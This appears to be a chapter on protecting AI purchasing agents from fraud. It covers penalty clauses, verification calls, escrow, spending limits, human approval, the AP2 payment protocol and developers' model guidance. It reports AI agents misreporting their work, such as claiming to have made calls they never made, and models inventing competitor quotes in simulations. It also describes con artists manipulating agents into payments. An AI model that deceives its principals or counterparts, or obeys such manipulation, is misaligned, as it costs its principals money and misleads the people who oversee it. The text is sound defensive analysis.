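Suppose the buyer and the wholesaler in the prisoner's dilemma add a clause requiring whoever withholds while the other performs to pay the other party 2. The payoffs are then as follows, with the buyer's first.

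| | Wholesaler ships | Wholesaler withholds |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer pays | 2, 2 | 2, 1 |
| Buyer withholds | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

Only the payoffs for the two outcomes in which one party cheats and the other cooperates have changed. If the buyer pays and the wholesaler keeps the goods, the wholesaler's payoff falls from 3 to 1 and the buyer's rises from 0 to 2. Shipping now earns the wholesaler 2 and withholding earns it 1, whatever the buyer does. The buyer gets 2 by paying even if the wholesaler cheats, so it no longer needs to judge whether the wholesaler is trustworthy.

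A smaller payment can deter cheating without fully covering the buyer's loss. If the clause requires a payment of t, a wholesaler that cheats a paying buyer gets 3 − t, so any t above 1 makes shipping more profitable than cheating. At t = 1.5, a wholesaler that cheats anyway, perhaps because it is badly run, leaves the buyer with 1.5, which is less than an honest deal would have brought but more than the 1 from no trade.

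All this works only if someone can tell whether the goods were shipped and can make the wholesaler pay. A fraudster who plans to abandon his company name will sign any clause. In that case, the vending company has to secure the money beforehand, either by taking a deposit from the wholesaler or by keeping its own payment out of the wholesaler's reach until the goods arrive.

### One request for $5,000

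Suppose the agent receives an email in the name of the company's old wholesaler, offering the Christmas stock if the company pays $5,000 in advance tonight into a new bank account. The wholesaler may have changed banks, a fraudster may be using its name, or the email may be genuine but the wholesaler is about to go out of business and unable to ship.

The agent can start by using a separate channel, such as the phone number in the company's records, to check who sent the email. If the check works, it saves the whole $5,000 from an impostor, while an honest wholesaler only has to answer one phone call. The check doesn't protect against a genuine wholesaler that won't deliver.

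The agent may also skip the check. In the con-artist tests by He and colleagues, every untrained model verified fewer than a third of the suspicious claims it encountered. The company can take the decision away from the agent by having its payment software reject any new account until someone has called to verify it.

A fraudster who controls the channel used for this check can still defeat it. At the hardest level of those tests, accomplices answered the agent's enquiries. Someone who has broken into the wholesaler's mailbox can confirm his own email, and someone who has already got a false phone number into the company's records can answer the call. Changes to contact details therefore need as much checking as changes to bank details.

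Escrow protects the company if the wholesaler is genuine but doesn't ship. A third party holds the $5,000 and releases it when the goods arrive, so if they never arrive, the company loses only the fee and some time. An honest wholesaler has to wait for its money. If it borrows at 10 per cent a year, a two-week wait for $5,000 costs it about $19, plus any share of the fee. It also has to trust the buyer not to take the goods and claim they never came.

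Escrow gives no protection if the fraudster recommends the escrow service and secretly owns it. It can also fail if a tracking number is enough to release the money, because the fraudster can ship a worthless package. And if the agent decides when to release the money, the fraudster can try again to persuade it.

Some honest wholesalers want payment in advance because they need the cash to buy the stock, so escrow doesn't suit them. The company can instead limit what it pays before delivery, say to $500 per supplier, so that it can lose at most $500 on this request, whatever the agent believes. An honest wholesaler then has to deliver in instalments or find the rest of the cash elsewhere.

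A spending limit does little if it is much higher than the sums fraudsters want. Some of the agents tested by He and colleagues had a daily allowance of $100,000, while the fraudsters started with requests such as $50 for parking and worked up to $3,000 for surgery. The limit also has to cover totals. A limit of 5,000 yuan on each payment would have allowed all six of GLM-5's payments to the supposed mother, which came to 10,250 yuan. A fraudster with ten company names can collect $500 under each, so the company also needs a limit on total payments to new suppliers. And a payment limit doesn't stop an agent from giving away stock, as the newsroom's vending machine did.

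A company can also base its limits on the size of past orders. In the earlier model of tit-for-tat, with an 80 per cent chance of another deal, cheating was profitable on any order more than 1.6 times the usual size. A company that normally orders $500 of snacks could cap its next order at $750, or 1.5 times the usual size. A wholesaler that wanted to keep the relationship would then gain nothing by cheating. One that planned to disappear would still cheat, but it would get $750 instead of the $5,000 for the Christmas stock.

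A cooling-off delay gives people time to stop a fraudulent payment, though it leaves the sum at risk unchanged. If the company's software holds the payment for 48 hours, the real wholesaler has time to answer a message, and the principal has time to notice the payment and cancel it. An honest seller waits two days for the money and may sell the stock to somebody else in the meantime. The delay is useless if nobody looks at the payment before it goes out. It also does little against a patient con artist, who may already have spent a week on friendly messages.

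Finally, the principal can approve the payment before the agent sends it. A person who knows that the old wholesaler has always accepted payment on delivery may notice at once that something is odd. Approval can prevent the whole loss, and it delays an honest seller by the time it takes somebody to read the request.

Human approval fails when the person sees only the agent's summary. An agent deceived by the fraudster will report that the wholesaler has confirmed its new account, and agents under attack sometimes claim to have made calls they never made. The approval screen should therefore show the payee, the amount and any change of account directly from the company's records. People who approve dozens of routine payments a day also tend to stop reading the details.

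None of these measures requires the agent to accuse anyone. It can thank the wholesaler for the offer and explain that the company phones before paying into any new account. An honest supplier has little reason to take offence at a rule that applies to everybody. Unlike a secret threshold for trust, a rule announced to suppliers in advance can also discourage a fraudster from trying.

### Payment schemes for agents

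A $500 limit protects the company only if nobody can persuade the agent to ignore it. Ordinary payment systems did little to help because they were designed for a person at the checkout. Nishant Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops sign-in standards, writes that these systems offer limited support for delegated authority and for verifiable evidence of what the user intended. Visa and Mastercard have launched schemes for payments by agents, and there is also an open protocol called AP2.

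AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* classes the agent itself as a potential attacker. It requires ordinary software, rather than a language model, to check every permission. When the user will be absent at the time of purchase, the process runs roughly as follows:

1. The agent drafts a mandate, a digital permission that states what it may buy and pay. The user reads and signs it on a screen that no language model controls.
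2. The agent finds the goods, and the merchant signs a checkout that fixes the details of the sale.
3. The agent signs a final mandate, which a digital fingerprint ties to that checkout.
4. The provider of the payment details checks the payment against the user's constraints before it releases them, and the merchant checks the purchase.
5. The parties issue signed receipts.

The protocol recommends that a mandate expire as soon as the task allows. An agent may present a second mandate under the same permission only if it has a receipt showing that the first one failed, so it can't spend the same permission twice. If the user is present, they approve the finished checkout directly.

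Suppose the vending company signs a mandate for up to $500 of snacks, valid until Friday. The $5,000 request fails the payment provider's check, however persuasive the email was. But a fake shop offering $450 of snacks could pass, unless the mandate also restricts which sellers the agent may use. The signatures prove only that the agent had permission to buy, not that the merchant will ship. A deceived agent might also draft an overly generous mandate, which a hurried principal might sign. The protocol offers no protection if the agent can also make ordinary bank transfers.

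AP2 settles little about liability. Its documentation lists accountability for fraudulent or mistaken purchases among the problems that current payment systems can't resolve. The mandates and receipts provide evidence of what each party saw and approved, but the specification doesn't cover how disputes are resolved. Who bears the loss will presumably depend on the payment provider's terms, the contract with the seller and local law. The evidence could hurt a company whose agent bought from a fake shop, because it would show that the company had authorised the purchase.

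### What developers want from their models

Developers' published guidance also covers how a model should treat people it doesn't work for. OpenAI's main guidance document is the Model Spec, which the company's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as a formal framework for model behaviour. OpenAI published a new version on October 29, 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight.

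Suppliers are not part of the Spec's chain of command. As Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises it, OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct applications within them, and users direct the model's work. Suppliers can still expect decent treatment under the Spec's values of honesty and care. Honesty means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about, and care includes attention to the people its work affects. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026) reports that this care extends beyond the user to people who appear in the work or rely on its results.

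Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models is more explicit about counterparts. It directs Claude to treat instructions from people other than its principals as information, not orders. In a negotiation, Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing its interests. Claude should be courteous to other AI agents that are courteous in return, but may treat them with suspicion once they are clearly adversarial or ill-intentioned. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) draws a broader contrast between the Spec's rules of action and the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue.

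According to both documents, an agent can be polite and truthful without giving in. The vending company's agent can stay honest without revealing that it would pay $100 a case, but not if it invents a cheaper quote from a competitor, as several models did in Andon Labs' simulations.

They differ more on when an agent should become guarded. Anthropic's example depends on the other agent's conduct, which is fair to honest counterparts but gives little protection against a con artist who behaves well until he has the money. One of OpenAI's examples depends on an event instead. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), the agent pays bills automatically but asks first if the bank details have changed. That agent would have stopped the $5,000 payment without suspecting anyone. Such an event is easy to define, but somebody has to think of it beforehand. A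 request for twice the usual deposit into the usual account would not trigger the same rule.

The new version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* makes third-party manipulation a separate category of risk, Mowshowitz reports. The earlier *Model Spec* (2025) listed being misled by a third party as one cause of misaligned goals, alongside misunderstandings such as deleting a user's files when asked to clean up the desktop.

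Another change concerns side effects that would burden the user well beyond what the request implies. 日本時事新聞 reports that a model needs explicit and specific permission for these. OpenAI moved this principle from the highest level, which nobody can override, to one that users can override. Mowshowitz regrets the move. It may matter little for protection against counterparts, since a supplier has no authority to override the principle on the user's behalf, but a fraudster could still try to convince the agent that the user has already agreed.

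Published guidance describes what developers want, but models often fall short of it. KIberblick quotes OpenAI's statement that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they teach little about difficult cases. A company that needs a firm limit on payments should put it in the payment software, even if the model's guidance calls for caution.

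### Keeping delegation worthwhile

A company that has to approve everything its agent does might as well do the buying itself. If the agent makes 1,000 payments a year and each approval takes three minutes, approving them all takes 50 hours, and some sellers will have found other customers before the approval arrives.

This objection is a strong reason not to check everything, but the company can match the checks to how much it could lose. As with screening, an approval is worthwhile if, on average, it prevents more loss than it costs.

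Suppose one request in 100 is fraudulent, the approver catches 80 per cent of frauds, and each approval costs $5 in staff time and delay. Approval pays for itself when the possible loss exceeds $5 / (0.01 × 0.8) = $625. If only 40 of the 1,000 payments exceed $625 and only those need approval, the company spends two hours a year on approvals instead of 50. The agent still does the searching, bargaining and paperwork for those 40 purchases, so the company gets much of the benefit of delegating them.

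Whether a payment needs human approval should depend on the risk of fraud as well as the amount. If one in five requests involving a changed bank account is fraudulent, approval is worthwhile above about $31. Almost every such request should therefore go to a person, even if the invoice is small, but the agent can usually pay a familiar supplier automatically if the account hasn't changed.

Fraudsters will adapt to a fixed limit. One who discovers the $625 threshold can send eight $600 invoices and collect $4,800 without review. A limit on the running total for each supplier would stop this. The company could also have a person review a random one in ten of the smaller payments, which would include at least one of the eight invoices 57 per cent of the time.

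Scaling works less well when the invoice amount doesn't show how much the company could lose. Sending a customer list to a stranger involves no payment, and a contract with a small deposit can commit the company to years of purchases. The company has to list such actions in advance and require approval for them whatever the price. If most of an agent's work involves such actions, the objection largely stands, and the company may do better to have the agent prepare the decisions and a person make them.
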